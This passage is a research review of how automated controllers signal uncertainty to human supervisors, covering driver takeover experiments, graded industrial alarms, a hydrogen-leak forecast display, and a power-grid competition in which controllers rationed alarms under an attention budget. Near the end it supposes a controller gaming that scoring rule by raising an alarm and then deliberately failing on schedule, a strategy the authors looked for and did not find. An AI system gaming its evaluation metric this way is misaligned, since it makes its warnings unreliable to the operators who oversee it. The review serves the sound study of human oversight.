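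However, the drivers didn't use most of the extra warning to take over. With the boxes, they took over on average about 3 seconds before the failure and 3 seconds after the beep. The boxes had already been emptying for 20 seconds by then. The drivers seem to have used the display to prepare, but waited for the alarm before acting.

Results on the word-matching task were similar. On the straight road, the request reduced activity on the task by 26 per cent over the last 30 seconds before the failure, and the boxes reduced it by 40 per cent, but the difference between the two displays was not significant. If drivers had worked at a steady pace and then stopped completely, they would have stopped about 8 seconds before the failure with the request and about 12 seconds before it with the boxes.

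Hopkins's instructions may account for some of the boxes' advantage. She told drivers with the boxes that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold. She told the other group that the request meant they should take over, but they had no earlier signal to act on, and she did not similarly encourage them to use their own judgement.

Every fall in the boxes was also followed by a failure, so the boxes in effect gave a 26-second warning that was always right. Hopkins acknowledges that this made the comparison unfair. A real monitor would often show rising uncertainty in situations that the controller then handled on its own, and drivers who had seen this happen a few times might wait longer to intervene. The experiment included no such cases, so it could not measure how many unnecessary interventions the boxes would cause.

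The benefits for driving quality were smaller. At the junction, drivers made smaller and steadier steering movements with the boxes than with the request. On the straight road, driving quality did not clearly differ. Both displays reduced the time any part of the car was outside its lane by about 1.6 seconds. Even this comparison partly reflects who took over first, because the car didn't veer off the straight road if the driver had already taken control.

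### How much depends on sound and timing

Much of the benefit in Hopkins's experiment seems to have come from the beep. Drivers put their hands on the wheel 2.4 seconds sooner at the junction and 5.0 seconds sooner on the straight road with the request alone than with no warning. Hopkins gave both displays the same sound because earlier research had found that drivers react faster to a warning they can see and hear than to one they can only see. Without the sound, the boxes might have been much less effective, particularly for drivers who were looking at the tablet.

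The timing of a takeover request can also affect takeover time more than the heartbeat did. Hopkins cites an earlier review in which requests usually came 3 to 8 seconds before a failure, with an average of 6. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, giving drivers 7 seconds instead of 5 slowed their takeovers by 0.79 seconds, about three times the difference between the heartbeat and control groups.

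An audible request with enough lead time is therefore a designer's first priority. On this evidence, an uncertainty display can't replace that request, but it can make it more useful by reducing what the driver still has to find out. These effect sizes come from different simulators, with different hazards and definitions of a takeover, so a designer can't use them to calculate exactly how much extra lead time would help as much as a better display.

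### When drivers wait to be asked

Drivers who know that an alarm will warn them may stop watching for hazards themselves. He, Kanaan and Donmez tested this in *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*. They divided 48 drivers into three groups, all using a car with systems that kept it in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The first group could see only whether these systems were on.

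The second group had a capability display, which drew up to four bars on the road ahead. The number of bars showed how sharply the vehicle in front could brake before the car could no longer stop in time. The car also issued a takeover request when it could not handle a situation. The bars showed the controller's limits rather than a probability of failure, but they gave drivers similar information about when to be careful. The third group had the same display plus a small map showing nearby vehicles, their likely paths and possible conflicts.

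Each driver met eight situations that an attentive person could anticipate. In one, a car in the next lane approached a slow lorry and pulled out in front of the driver. In four situations the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision, while the automated car could handle the other four alone. The researchers checked whether drivers acted before the event began, or prepared by moving a foot towards the brake or a hand towards the wheel.

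Nobody in the capability group acted early in any of the 128 situations they met, although a few prepared. The odds of acting or preparing early were 3.8 times higher in the group with no information about the controller's limits. The capability group also took longer to notice the clues on the road and spent more time on a word-matching task. Adding the traffic map reversed this, and the odds of anticipating an event were 2.6 times higher than in the group with the simplest display.

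But when intervention was necessary, the capability group kept a longer minimum gap than the group with the simplest display, and the group with the map kept the longest. The gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, which is not the same as time to collision. Part of the capability group's advantage presumably came from the request, which was always right and sounded as soon as the event began.

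Helldin and colleagues found something similar, with drivers looking away more but responding well when they had to. They saw this as a benefit, whereas He and colleagues warned of overreliance. Both groups of drivers are using their time sensibly if the warning always comes, but if it can fail, a driver who has stopped looking for clues has little else to depend on.

The capability group also reported the most trust, averaging 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the group with the simplest display. Drivers with the map averaged 0.9 points higher than the simplest-display group, but the study doesn't report the difference between the map and capability groups as significant. The map group was much more likely than the capability group to anticipate trouble, so a designer who chose the display with the highest trust ratings would have chosen the one that discouraged anticipation.

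### Experience and training

In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues displayed the uncertainty of several of the controller's functions separately instead of combining them into one figure. In the simulator, this display helped less experienced drivers most with takeovers. Drivers' comments in interviews indicated that the extra workload was a major obstacle to these benefits.

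He and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their traffic map. Experienced drivers kept a longer minimum gap with the map than with either of the other displays, while novices showed no significant improvement. A display of which function was uncertain may have given novices information that experienced drivers could already guess, whereas the map required drivers to work out how the traffic would develop. No experiment has tested the two displays on the same people, so this explanation is speculative.

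Almost everyone in these experiments had more preparation than an ordinary driver would. Kunze and colleagues' participants practised for 30 to 40 minutes before the heartbeat drive, and their practice included several emergency manoeuvres. Hopkins tested her drivers on the system's limits and let them experience both kinds of failure in advance. The study by He and colleagues included a practice event that required a takeover. By contrast, Hopkins cites a 2008 publication in which 70 per cent of drivers did not know the manufacturers' limits for their cars' assistance systems.

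Practice can improve takeovers without any uncertainty display. Hopkins describes research in which drivers who were familiar with takeover requests responded faster and kept a longer time to collision. Training therefore probably improved the performance of both groups in each experiment. It is harder to say whether training made the displays look more or less useful, because untrained drivers might have more to gain from a warning but might also fail to understand it.

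In *Does a Confidence Level for Automated Driving Time Estimations Improve the Subjective Evaluation…*, Hecht, Danner and colleagues (2020) gave drivers a confidence display without explaining it. The car counted down the minutes until the driver would have to take over, and the display showed how likely that estimate was to hold. In a preliminary test, four of five people mistook a vertical confidence bar for the time remaining, so the researchers replaced it with a symbol like a phone's signal-strength icon and added a text label.

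The 32 drivers in the main experiment used phones or tablets during automated drives in a city or on a motorway. The countdown sometimes jumped by two or three minutes. The confidence symbol had no significant effect on trust, acceptance, usability or frustration, and 21 drivers preferred the version without it. Only six felt the symbol helped them plan what they were doing. Of the 16 who noticed that the countdown had jumped in both directions, three preferred having the symbol.

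The study didn't measure takeover performance, so it can't show that the symbol was useless for safety. Drivers in both versions also heard warnings 28, 14 and 7 seconds before they had to take over, and they had nothing important to finish in the meantime. An uncertain countdown might matter more to someone on a work call than to someone playing a game. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that people will naturally understand and want any honest statement of uncertainty. Hecht and colleagues also describe an experiment by Large and colleagues in which some drivers adapted their activities to a coloured reliability bar while others didn't notice it had changed.

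### Failures without a request

A controller that doesn't detect its own failure can't request a takeover. In Hopkins's drives without a display, when the car veered off the straight road without warning, drivers took over about 1.2 seconds after the failure began. Part of the car was outside its lane for an average of 2.0 seconds in one group and 2.6 in the other. Those drivers had already experienced the same kind of failure in training and knew that the system was imperfect.

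In the experiments by Hopkins, He and colleagues, and Kunze and colleagues, drivers with an uncertainty or capability display always received an audible warning when they had to intervene. The experiments therefore didn't test whether an uncertainty display helps when it rises before a failure that triggers no alarm, where it could be especially valuable. The researchers also scripted the signals or took them from the simulator's data, so the displays had none of the errors that a real estimate would have. As a result, the experiments can't show what happens when the display indicates no problem and the controller fails anyway.

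As a rough illustration, suppose a driver avoids 60 per cent of dangerous failures without a display. With one, she avoids 95 per cent of the failures it warns her about but only 30 per cent of the rest, because she is more often looking at something else. The display then makes her safer overall only if it warns her of more than 46 per cent of failures. If she relaxes further and avoids just 10 per cent of the failures that come without a warning, it has to catch more than 59 per cent. The trained probe that Liang, Lou and colleagues tested on new routes caught between 50 and 72 per cent, and often too late for a person to respond. With a monitor like that, whether the display made driving safer could depend on how much drivers relaxed when it gave no warning.

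## Graded alarms and uncertain readings in process control

Almost all the takeover requests in the driving experiments were right, so drivers had little reason to doubt them. Researchers who study industrial control rooms have instead tested how people respond to alarms when many are false, they know how often, and they have other work to do.

### How often people answer an unreliable alarm

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarises two experiments from 1995 on the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues measured response times and found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39 per cent of warnings were real, but slowly when only 25 per cent were. Bliss and colleagues counted responses and found that people ignored more alarms when a smaller share of them were real (a lower positive predictive value). Most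 participants seemed to use *probability matching*, which means they matched their response rate to that share, answering roughly half of the alarms when half were real.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate at which they are real, produces more errors than always choosing the response that is more often right. If 30 per cent of alarms are real and the operator can't tell which, ignoring them all is right 70 per cent of the time, while answering a random 30 per cent is right only 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

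Manzey and colleagues tested whether individuals behave this way. They put 56 students in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. The students did subtractions to order chemicals while about six containers of the finished product a minute went through an automatic quality check. A red light meant the system had judged a container faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. The student had no other information about the container.

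In every condition, the alarm caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers changed its predictive value, the share of alarms that were real, only by changing how many containers were faulty. By Bayes' rule, about 5 per cent of containers must have been faulty when 10 per cent of alarms were real, and about 82 per cent when 90 per cent were real.

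The average response rates looked like matching, where people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are real. By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16 per cent of alarms when 10 per cent were real, and almost all of them when 70 or 90 per cent were. But the individual records looked quite different. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine-tenths of them, 3 answered practically every one, and 16 answered some and ignored others. Even this last group didn't match closely, answering 66 per cent of alarms when half were real, for example. An average response rate of 50 per cent may therefore not describe any individual operator.

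Ignoring these alarms could be reasonable. The students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either kind of error, so ignoring an alarm that was usually false earned more points than responding to it. It also left more time for ordering chemicals, and the students with less reliable alarms completed more orders.

### When people can check first

In a second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always revealed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10 per cent of alarms were real, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98 per cent. When 70 per cent were real, they made the right decision on only 82 per cent, because they responded to more alarms without checking.

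All this checking took time from the other task. Students whose alarms were real half the time or less averaged about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The students also worried more about misses than the points system justified. Many accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a good container when 90 per cent of alarms were real, but hardly any accepted the same risk of letting a faulty one through when 10 per cent were real.

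Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds had little effect on how often 60 new students checked alarms. Giving another 60 students a third task, exchanging coolant in a series of tanks, had a much larger effect. These students ignored most alarms when only 10 per cent were real, although they could have checked each one in eight seconds. An operator may therefore ignore a warning because she is busy, even when she has the information to verify it.

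Students also relied more on the absence of an alarm when they were busier. When 93 per cent of green lights were right, students checked about 40 per cent of them with two tasks, but only about 9 per cent with three. When 98 per cent were right, students with two tasks checked almost none. If operators of an automated plant behave the same way, the busiest ones will be the least likely to discover a failure that triggers no alarm.

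### Alarms with more than two levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed keeping an alarm's threshold low, so that it misses few real problems, but telling operators how likely each alert is to be real. A *likelihood alarm system* has three or more levels, each representing a different probability of a real problem. The simplest version has a green light, a yellow warning and a red alarm.

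The extra level might also protect the operator's trust. A yellow light means only that there may be a problem, so if nothing turns out to be wrong, she needn't conclude that the system made a mistake. But people may answer fewer alerts overall, including some real ones.

In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared a three-level alarm with a binary one, which has only red and green. Both began to alert at the same threshold. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports that 43 per cent of the binary alarms were real, and participants answered about 70 per cent of them. With the graded system, 88 per cent of red alarms were real and participants answered 99 per cent. Only 29 per cent of yellow warnings were real, and participants answered 31 per cent.

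Participants answered fewer alerts with the graded system, about 47 per cent of them, but most of those they ignored were false. Assuming the same mix of red and yellow alerts as in the researchers' next experiment, we estimate that the graded system would reduce unnecessary responses from about 27 to 13 in every 68 alerts. It would also reduce the share of real problems that people answered from 70 to 64 per cent.

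Wiczorek and Manzey also found that trust and performance on both tasks were higher with the graded system. Letting participants check the alerts improved their decisions with both systems. It hurt their performance on the other task only with the binary alarm, perhaps because participants using the graded system felt less need to check its red light, which was nearly always right. Results were best when participants had graded alarms and could check them.

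### Three levels against four

Wiczorek and colleagues then tested whether a fourth level would help. They divided 44 students among a binary alarm, a three-level system and a four-level system with an amber warning between yellow and red. The students again inspected containers while ordering chemicals, and they couldn't check whether an alert was real. Each student practised on 100 containers, hearing a sound after every mistake, then learned the true predictive value of each colour and judged another 100 containers. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty, and every system gave 68 alerts.

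| System | Colour of alert | Alerts | Share that were real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with a three-level alarm than with a binary one, and fewer still with four levels. Both graded systems reduced unnecessary rework. Neither significantly reduced the number of faulty containers that students let through, an error Wiczorek and colleagues consider more relevant to safety.

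The scoring helps to explain this pattern. Students lost two points for each wrong decision. If an alert is real with probability *p*, a student loses an average of 2(1 − *p*) points by answering it and 2*p* points by ignoring it. A student who wants the most points should therefore answer only alerts that are real more than half the time.

With the binary alarm, the best policy is to ignore all 68 alerts, which produces about 29 errors, one for each real problem. With three levels, the best policy is to answer red and ignore yellow. About 2 of the red alarms are false and about 15 of the yellow warnings are real, for a total of about 17 errors. With four levels, the best policy also produces about 17 errors (2 on red, 9 on amber and 6 on yellow). The student makes the same number of errors by answering amber as by ignoring it, because half of those warnings are real.

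A student who followed the best policy would therefore gain nothing from the fourth level, but the actual students did gain from it. To see why, we can estimate the errors their responses would produce. The calculation assumes that they chose at random among alerts of the same colour, because they could not tell the real ones from the false ones.

| System | Errors under the best policy | Estimated errors from actual responses | Unnecessary rework | Faulty containers missed |
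|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 29 | 35 | 22 | 13 |
| Three levels | 17 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| Four levels | 17 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

(Rounding makes the parts of the second row add up to one too many.)

In both graded systems, students answered about a dozen doubtful warnings. With three levels, those warnings were yellow and 71 per cent of them were false, so answering 12 of them added about 5 errors. With four levels, nearly all the doubtful warnings they answered were amber, and answering those was no worse than ignoring them. By this estimate, misses may also have fallen slightly, from 13 to 9, but an experiment with about 15 students per group could easily fail to detect that change.

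### Treating yellow as green

Wiczorek and colleagues suggest another explanation. Students answered all the red alarms and most of the amber ones, but only 1 of the 34 yellow warnings. They may have reduced the four colours to two, treating yellow like green. If so, an ordinary binary alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. In this experiment, it would have sounded 34 times and been right 68 per cent of the time.

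*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this idea by comparing three-level and four-level systems with two binary alarms, one with a lenient threshold and one with a strict one. The study measured how well the person and the alarm together separated real problems from false ones. Only the four-level system and the strict binary alarm did better on this measure than the lenient binary alarm. The strict binary alarm also led to the fewest misses of all four systems, even though a strict threshold leaves more real problems without an alert.

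The earlier numbers suggest a possible explanation. In the four-level system, about 6 of the faulty containers had a yellow warning, which students almost always ignored, so a stricter alarm that left out these warnings would lose very little. Students also ignored a third of the amber warnings, and about 3 of the ones they ignored were real. If the same 18 containers had set off a plain red alarm that was right about 70 per cent of the time, students would probably have answered nearly all of them, as they did in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. However, Zirk and colleagues may have set their thresholds differently.

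Adding levels beyond four seems to have little effect. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) compared three, four and five levels with 48 participants, who made more correct decisions with four or five than with three. Four and five did not differ significantly, and Balaud and Manzey recommend four. Zirk and colleagues' result is a reason to try a stricter binary alarm first, because it is simpler to build and learn.

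### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

An unnecessary rework and a missed fault rarely cost a real plant the same amount. If a miss costs *r* times as much as an unnecessary response, the operator should answer whenever

*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

A graded alarm can lose its advantage when a miss is much worse than an unnecessary response. If a miss is four times as bad, the operator should answer any alert that is real more than 20 per cent of the time. In the three-level system, she should then answer both red and yellow alerts, just as she should answer every alert from the binary alarm. In the four-level system, she could still ignore yellow warnings, 18 per cent of which are real, until a miss is about 4.6 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Beyond that point, she should answer every alert in all three systems.

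An extra alarm level improves the best policy only when it separates alerts worth answering from alerts worth ignoring. In a real plant, failures are much rarer than in the chemical-plant experiments, and a low-level warning might be correct 1 per cent of the time. Answering it would then be worthwhile only if missing a failure were more than 99 times as bad as answering a false alarm. The levels could also help an operator who faces several alerts at once choose which to deal with first, but the experiments didn't test this because they showed students one container at a time.

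Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that a graded alarm reduced misses. Thirty students each did a tracking task and a fuel-management task while engine alarms appeared on a second screen. To answer an alarm, they had to look up the oil temperature and pressure, then decide whether to reset the engine. In each half-hour session, 18 of 100 alarms were real. The binary system gave the same yellow "WARNING" every time. The graded system gave 84 of these warnings, 4 of them real, and 16 red "DANGER" alarms, 14 of them real.

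| | Real alarms answered | False alarms answered |
|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 56% | 54% |
| Graded alarm | 80% | 27% |

With the binary alarm, students answered real and false alarms at nearly the same rate because the two looked and sounded identical. The graded alarm helped them more with real alarms during the busy first and last quarters of the session, which were meant to resemble take-off and landing.

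Students with the binary alarm ignored alarms they should have checked. They lost three points for ignoring a real alarm, whereas checking a false one and then cancelling it did not change their score overall. Under the scoring rules, a student who always made the right decision after looking should have checked any alarm with more than a one-in-seven chance of being real, leaving aside the time that checking took from the other tasks. Binary alarms were real 18 per cent of the time, so the best policy was to check them all and catch all 18 problems. On average, students missed about 8. With the graded alarm, the best policy was to ignore every yellow warning, which would have missed 4 problems, and students missed about 4. The graded alarm reduced misses because students used it more sensibly, even though perfect use of the binary alarm would have caught more.

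The detector also separated safe from dangerous states much better than the one in Wiczorek and colleagues' chemical plant experiment. The centres of its scores for the two states were about 4 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.7 in the plant. Red alarms therefore covered 14 of the 18 real engine problems, but only about 14 of the 29 real problems that triggered alerts in the plant. People reliably answer red alarms, so a graded system is more likely to reduce misses when most real problems trigger one.

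Failure detectors for AI controllers may be closer to the chemical plant's alarm. On new routes, the best result for Liang, Lou and colleagues' driving probe implies a separation of about 1.9 standard deviations, if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. A graded alarm based on that probe would probably show many real failures as yellow warnings. No experiment has tested this with operators.

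### Costly checks and response times

Graded alarms can lose their advantage when each alert takes longer to check. In Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey's *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, participants could check alerts against other data. When checking took longer, the graded system was no better than a binary alarm. Changing the proportions of the different kinds of alert did not affect performance. In a real plant, checking a warning might mean sending someone to look at a valve, which takes far longer than opening an image on a screen.

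The experiments also provide very little evidence on whether graded alarms make people respond sooner. Getty and colleagues measured response times but used only one kind of warning. Manzey and colleagues, Wiczorek and colleagues, and Bustamante and Bliss reported how many alerts people answered. In the simulated plant, an answer after one second counted the same as one just before the five-second limit. Graded alarms may speed up responses to red alerts, because people have less to think about, and slow responses to yellow ones, but these results can't establish either effect.

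In *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, Rieger, Koob and colleagues use a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence that accumulates until it reaches a limit and accounts for both the choice and the time it takes. They report that this can reveal effects that standard analyses would be unlikely to capture. Such a model could distinguish operators who answer slowly because they want more evidence from those who do so because the evidence is poor.

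Most participants were students working in sessions of an hour or two, and 18 to 43 per cent of the binary alarms in the comparisons were real. An operator might ignore red alarms as well if only one alarm in a thousand were real. The best-supported conclusion is therefore a relative one, that people answer a larger share of the alarms they know are more reliable.

### Rules for answering alarms

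An organisation can also decide in advance how operators should respond to alarms. Manzey and colleagues recommend different rules depending on whether operators can verify an alarm. When operators can't, and more than half of the alarms are real, people respond to nearly all of them anyway. The researchers therefore see little need for a person to decide, and the system might as well respond automatically.

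Manzey and colleagues recommend a clear, binding rule to respond to every alarm if most alarms are false but a miss could be disastrous. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which warns of other aircraft. Manzey and colleagues write that most chemical-plant control rooms have a similar rule. When the system may also miss problems, they want operators to keep checking the raw readings even when there is no alarm.

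A binding rule prevents people from gambling on which alarms to ignore, but they still spend time on every false alarm. The rule also conflicts with graded alarms, which are meant to let operators treat some alerts as less important. A plant could combine the two by requiring a fixed response for each level, such as "check the pressure" for yellow and "shut the valve" for red. The experiments so far have left people free to choose their response, so the benefit of doing this is unknown.

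When operators can verify alarms, Manzey and colleagues advise making checks easy and keeping workload moderate. Their fourth experiment supports the workload advice particularly well, because students with too many tasks started ignoring alarms they could have checked.

### Readings with a margin of error

Operators watch many continuous readings, such as the level in a tank, and a faulty sensor can make any of them wrong. *Ecological interfaces* display the physical relationships between readings, so an operator can see, for example, when the flow into a tank doesn't match the flow out and the change in level. A mismatch could mean a leak or a faulty sensor.

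Suppose a full pipe receives 10 litres a second but delivers only 9.8 because 0.2 litres a second leak out. If each flow meter has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 litres a second, the difference between them has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.42, too large for a single pair of readings to show the leak reliably. Averaging 100 readings divides the random error by 10, to about 0.04, which makes the leak obvious. But if the meters give one reading per second, averaging takes 100 seconds from the operator's lead time.

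A band around the difference would show the operator how much of the mismatch could be noise. She could decide whether to wait for the band to narrow or send someone to inspect the pipe immediately. The band would mislead her if one meter always read 0.2 too high. Averaging doesn't remove a constant error, so the band would keep narrowing around a false difference and suggest a leak that didn't exist. This example follows from statistics alone and doesn't show that operators would use the band well.

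### A forecast of leaking hydrogen

A predictive display forecasts future readings, which adds the forecast's uncertainty to the sensor's. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes one designed for control rooms that supervise ships taking on hydrogen fuel. Hydrogen can burn once it reaches 4 per cent of the air, and at that point an independent emergency shutdown stops the refuelling automatically. A shutdown is costly, so the display is meant to warn operators early enough to slow the flow of fuel or turn on ventilation first.

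The software starts when any sensor reads more than 0.9 per cent hydrogen. Over the next 10 seconds, an ensemble of seven small neural networks estimates how fast the gas is leaking. A Gaussian process then forecasts how the gas will spread, including in places without a sensor. The operator sees one map of the forecast concentration and another of its uncertainty. The proposed display also sorts the forecasts into three zones, much like a three-level alarm: below the limit, approaching it and reaching it. In the middle zone, it recommends preventive action and leaves the decision to the operator.

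Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to be cautious when uncertainty is high, and to trigger a safety measure rather than hold back. This differs from the usual advice about decision aids, which is to rely more on one's own judgement when the aid's confidence is low. Caution makes sense here because, when the forecast is below the limit, greater uncertainty raises the chance of exceeding it. If the forecast is 3 per cent hydrogen and its error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chance of exceeding the 4 per cent limit is about 2 per cent. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the chance is about 31 per cent. Turning on a fan costs much less than a shutdown, so the less certain forecast could easily justify it, even at the same predicted concentration. An operator who looked only at the three zones would not see this difference.

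However, the measured uncertainty was so large that this advice could cause many false alarms. On test data, the 95 per cent intervals averaged 12.8 percentage points wide, about three times the 4 per cent limit. They were also wider than they should have been, containing the true value 99 per cent of the time, while the 50 per cent intervals contained it 88 per cent of the time. Flehmig and colleagues consider this acceptable because too little confidence is safer than too much. That is true of a single forecast, but operators who repeatedly turn on ventilation for leaks that never approach the limit may start to ignore the display.

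The forecasts were least reliable for the worst leaks. The networks severely underestimated leaks of more than 1 gram per second, which were rare in the training data, so the forecast concentration was also too low. Flehmig and colleagues propose flagging cases where the seven networks disagree, but the networks can also agree on a wrong answer. The independent shutdown would still work if the forecast failed.

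Across all leaks, the average error was 1.8 percentage points when the software was given the true leak rate and 2.5 when it estimated the rate. An error of 2.5 points is large for a display meant to show whether the gas will reach 4 per cent. The test readings averaged about 10 per cent hydrogen, so these figures mostly reflect conditions in which the shutdown would already have started. They don't show how accurate the forecasts are just below the limit, where an early warning would be most useful.

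Flehmig and colleagues did not test the display with operators, so their advice to act when uncertainty is high is a recommendation that has yet to be tested in their work. They trained and tested the software on 32 experiments and simulations of hydrogen leaking into a 5.8-metre channel, and describe the results as a proof of concept. They measured forecast accuracy, but not how many seconds of warning operators would get or whether operators would use that time. They add that operators should help develop such systems or, failing that, be trained to interpret the uncertainty.

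The design follows ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on using AI in safety-related systems. The report sorts AI systems by how much they influence safety functions. Flehmig and colleagues place theirs in the category with the least influence, because it only gives advice and cannot interfere with the shutdown. But an operator who sees a forecast may still check the raw sensor readings less often, as the busy students did when the light was green.

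## Choosing when the controller should ask for help

The proposed hydrogen display leaves some decisions to the operator, while a separate shutdown happens automatically. Designers of other controllers can similarly show an uncertainty estimate continuously, sound an alert when it passes a threshold, or have the controller fall back to a safe action on its own.

### Showing, alerting or falling back

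| Use of the estimate | What the operator has to do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous display** | check it often enough and judge what the level means | she is busy, or has stopped looking |
| **Alert above a threshold** | be free to respond at a moment she didn't choose | most alerts are false, they come too late, or many arrive together |
| **Automatic fallback** | nothing at first, though she may have to restart the controller | no safe action exists, or a needless fallback does harm |

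A continuous display shows the early, weak evidence that a threshold discards. In Gerber and colleagues' experiment, however, interruptions drew people away from a film, but bars alone did not.

Automatic fallback works best when the safe action causes little disruption, as when a pump can stop. No person filters out the false alarms, so each one causes a needless stop. A power network has no equivalent safe action, because cutting off customers is the outcome its operators are trying to prevent.

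The best choice also depends on whether anyone is free to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure costs 1,000, stopping costs 20 whether or not it was necessary, and asking an operator costs 2 in interrupted work. Let *p* be the probability that the controller will fail and *r* the chance that the operator responds in time to prevent it. The expected costs are:

- carry on: 1,000*p*
- ask: 2 + 1,000*p*(1 − *r*)
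- stop: 20

A fixed threshold suits only one level of operator availability. If the operator responds in time on 80 per cent of occasions, the controller should carry on while *p* is below 0.25 per cent, ask between 0.25 and 9 per cent, and stop above that. If she does so on only 20 per cent of occasions, asking is best only when *p* is between 1 and 2.25 per cent. If she does so on only 5 per cent, asking is never best, and the controller should stop whenever *p* is above 2 per cent.

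Research on when to ask for help has focused on the machine's uncertainty. Moghaddam and Alipour describe robots that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help. Only 10 of the 50 works they review model any uncertainty about the person. They also cite an analysis of systems that hand off difficult cases, where a simple confidence threshold was good enough only under restrictive conditions.

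A controller can ask for help without handing over control. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause it while children walk past, park it herself, or make it turn earlier to avoid the soil around a tree. In each case the automation resumes afterwards. Herrmann argues that people should have to monitor an AI system only on specific occasions, and that a system that repeatedly needs the same correction should be replaced or reconfigured.

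### A budget for the operator's attention

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 100 participants built controllers for a simulated power network. Each controller had to keep the network running and alert an operator when it was likely to fail, but each alert counted against the controller.

The network was a third of a standard test grid. Every five minutes, the controller could switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections at a substation or change how much the power stations produced. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically. Its power then flowed through other lines and could overload them. Each test run covered a week and ended early if any customers lost their supply.

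An alarm had to name one of three regions where the trouble would start. The *attention budget* limited the number of alarms:

1. Each alarm cost 1 unit.
2. The budget recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of 3.
3. A controller with less than 1 unit left could not send an alarm.

The budget refilled at 1.5 alarms per day, so a controller that had emptied it had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm, and two days for the budget to return to its maximum.

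Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes before a failure as the ideal time for an alarm, because an operator would need time to study the problem. They considered the last 10 minutes too late, and more than an hour ahead not selective enough. If a usable alarm came *m* minutes before a failure, the published formula gave

alarm score = 100 × (1 − |35 − *m*|/25) × *F*

where *F* was 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. If the controller had sent several usable alarms, the best one counted. A run without a failure scored 100, and a failure without a usable alarm scored −200. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of the final result, and the cost of operating the network made up the rest.

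An alarm 50 minutes ahead is 15 minutes from the ideal time, so it earns 100 × (1 − 15/25) = 40 points if the region is right and about 27 if it's wrong. However, the scores in the paper's results fit a different rule, which squares the fraction before subtracting it from 1. Under that rule, the same alarm earns 64 points if the region is right and about 43 if it's wrong.

A controller that failed after a perfectly timed warning scored the same as one that didn't fail, and 300 points higher than one that failed without warning. A controller that predicted its own eventual failure might therefore have scored higher by raising an alarm and then causing a failure 35 minutes later. Marot and colleagues looked for this strategy in the failures of the two best controllers and found no sign of it.

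The competition used a formula in place of a human operator, so its results can't show whether rationing alarms leads people to intervene earlier or better. The formula also leaves out much of what makes people ignore alarms. A false alarm used as much of the budget as a real one, although the same paper argues that relevant warnings should strengthen the relationship between operator and software and irrelevant ones should weaken it. The budget recovered as quickly after false alarms as after useful ones, and no faster on a quiet night than during a crisis. When the budget was full, an alarm carried almost no penalty, because the budget could not have risen any further.

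### How well the controllers chose their moments

The two best controllers each completed 16 of the 24 test weeks. The winner gave a usable warning, 15 to 45 minutes ahead, before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up did so before 4 of its 8. In six of the seven failures without a usable warning, the last alarm came 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and had no budget left for another.

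The warnings were much worse at predicting where the trouble would start. The published scores imply that only one of the nine usable alarms identified the right region, which is no better than guessing among three regions. An operator who trusted the other eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the network.

Most alarms were also false, in the sense that the controller did not then fail. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the days it kept the network running, but failed only 8 times. The budget limited how often the controllers could raise alarms without making those alarms reliable.

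The winner seems to have saved its alarm budget by looking ahead. When a line became overloaded, it searched for a sequence of up to four actions to relieve it, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads, and spent 10 per cent of the time with too little budget for an alarm, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner. Some alarms were well timed partly by luck. In two of the test weeks, both controllers sent their last alarm at about the right time, but Marot and colleagues think the controllers would probably have sent another if they had had the budget.

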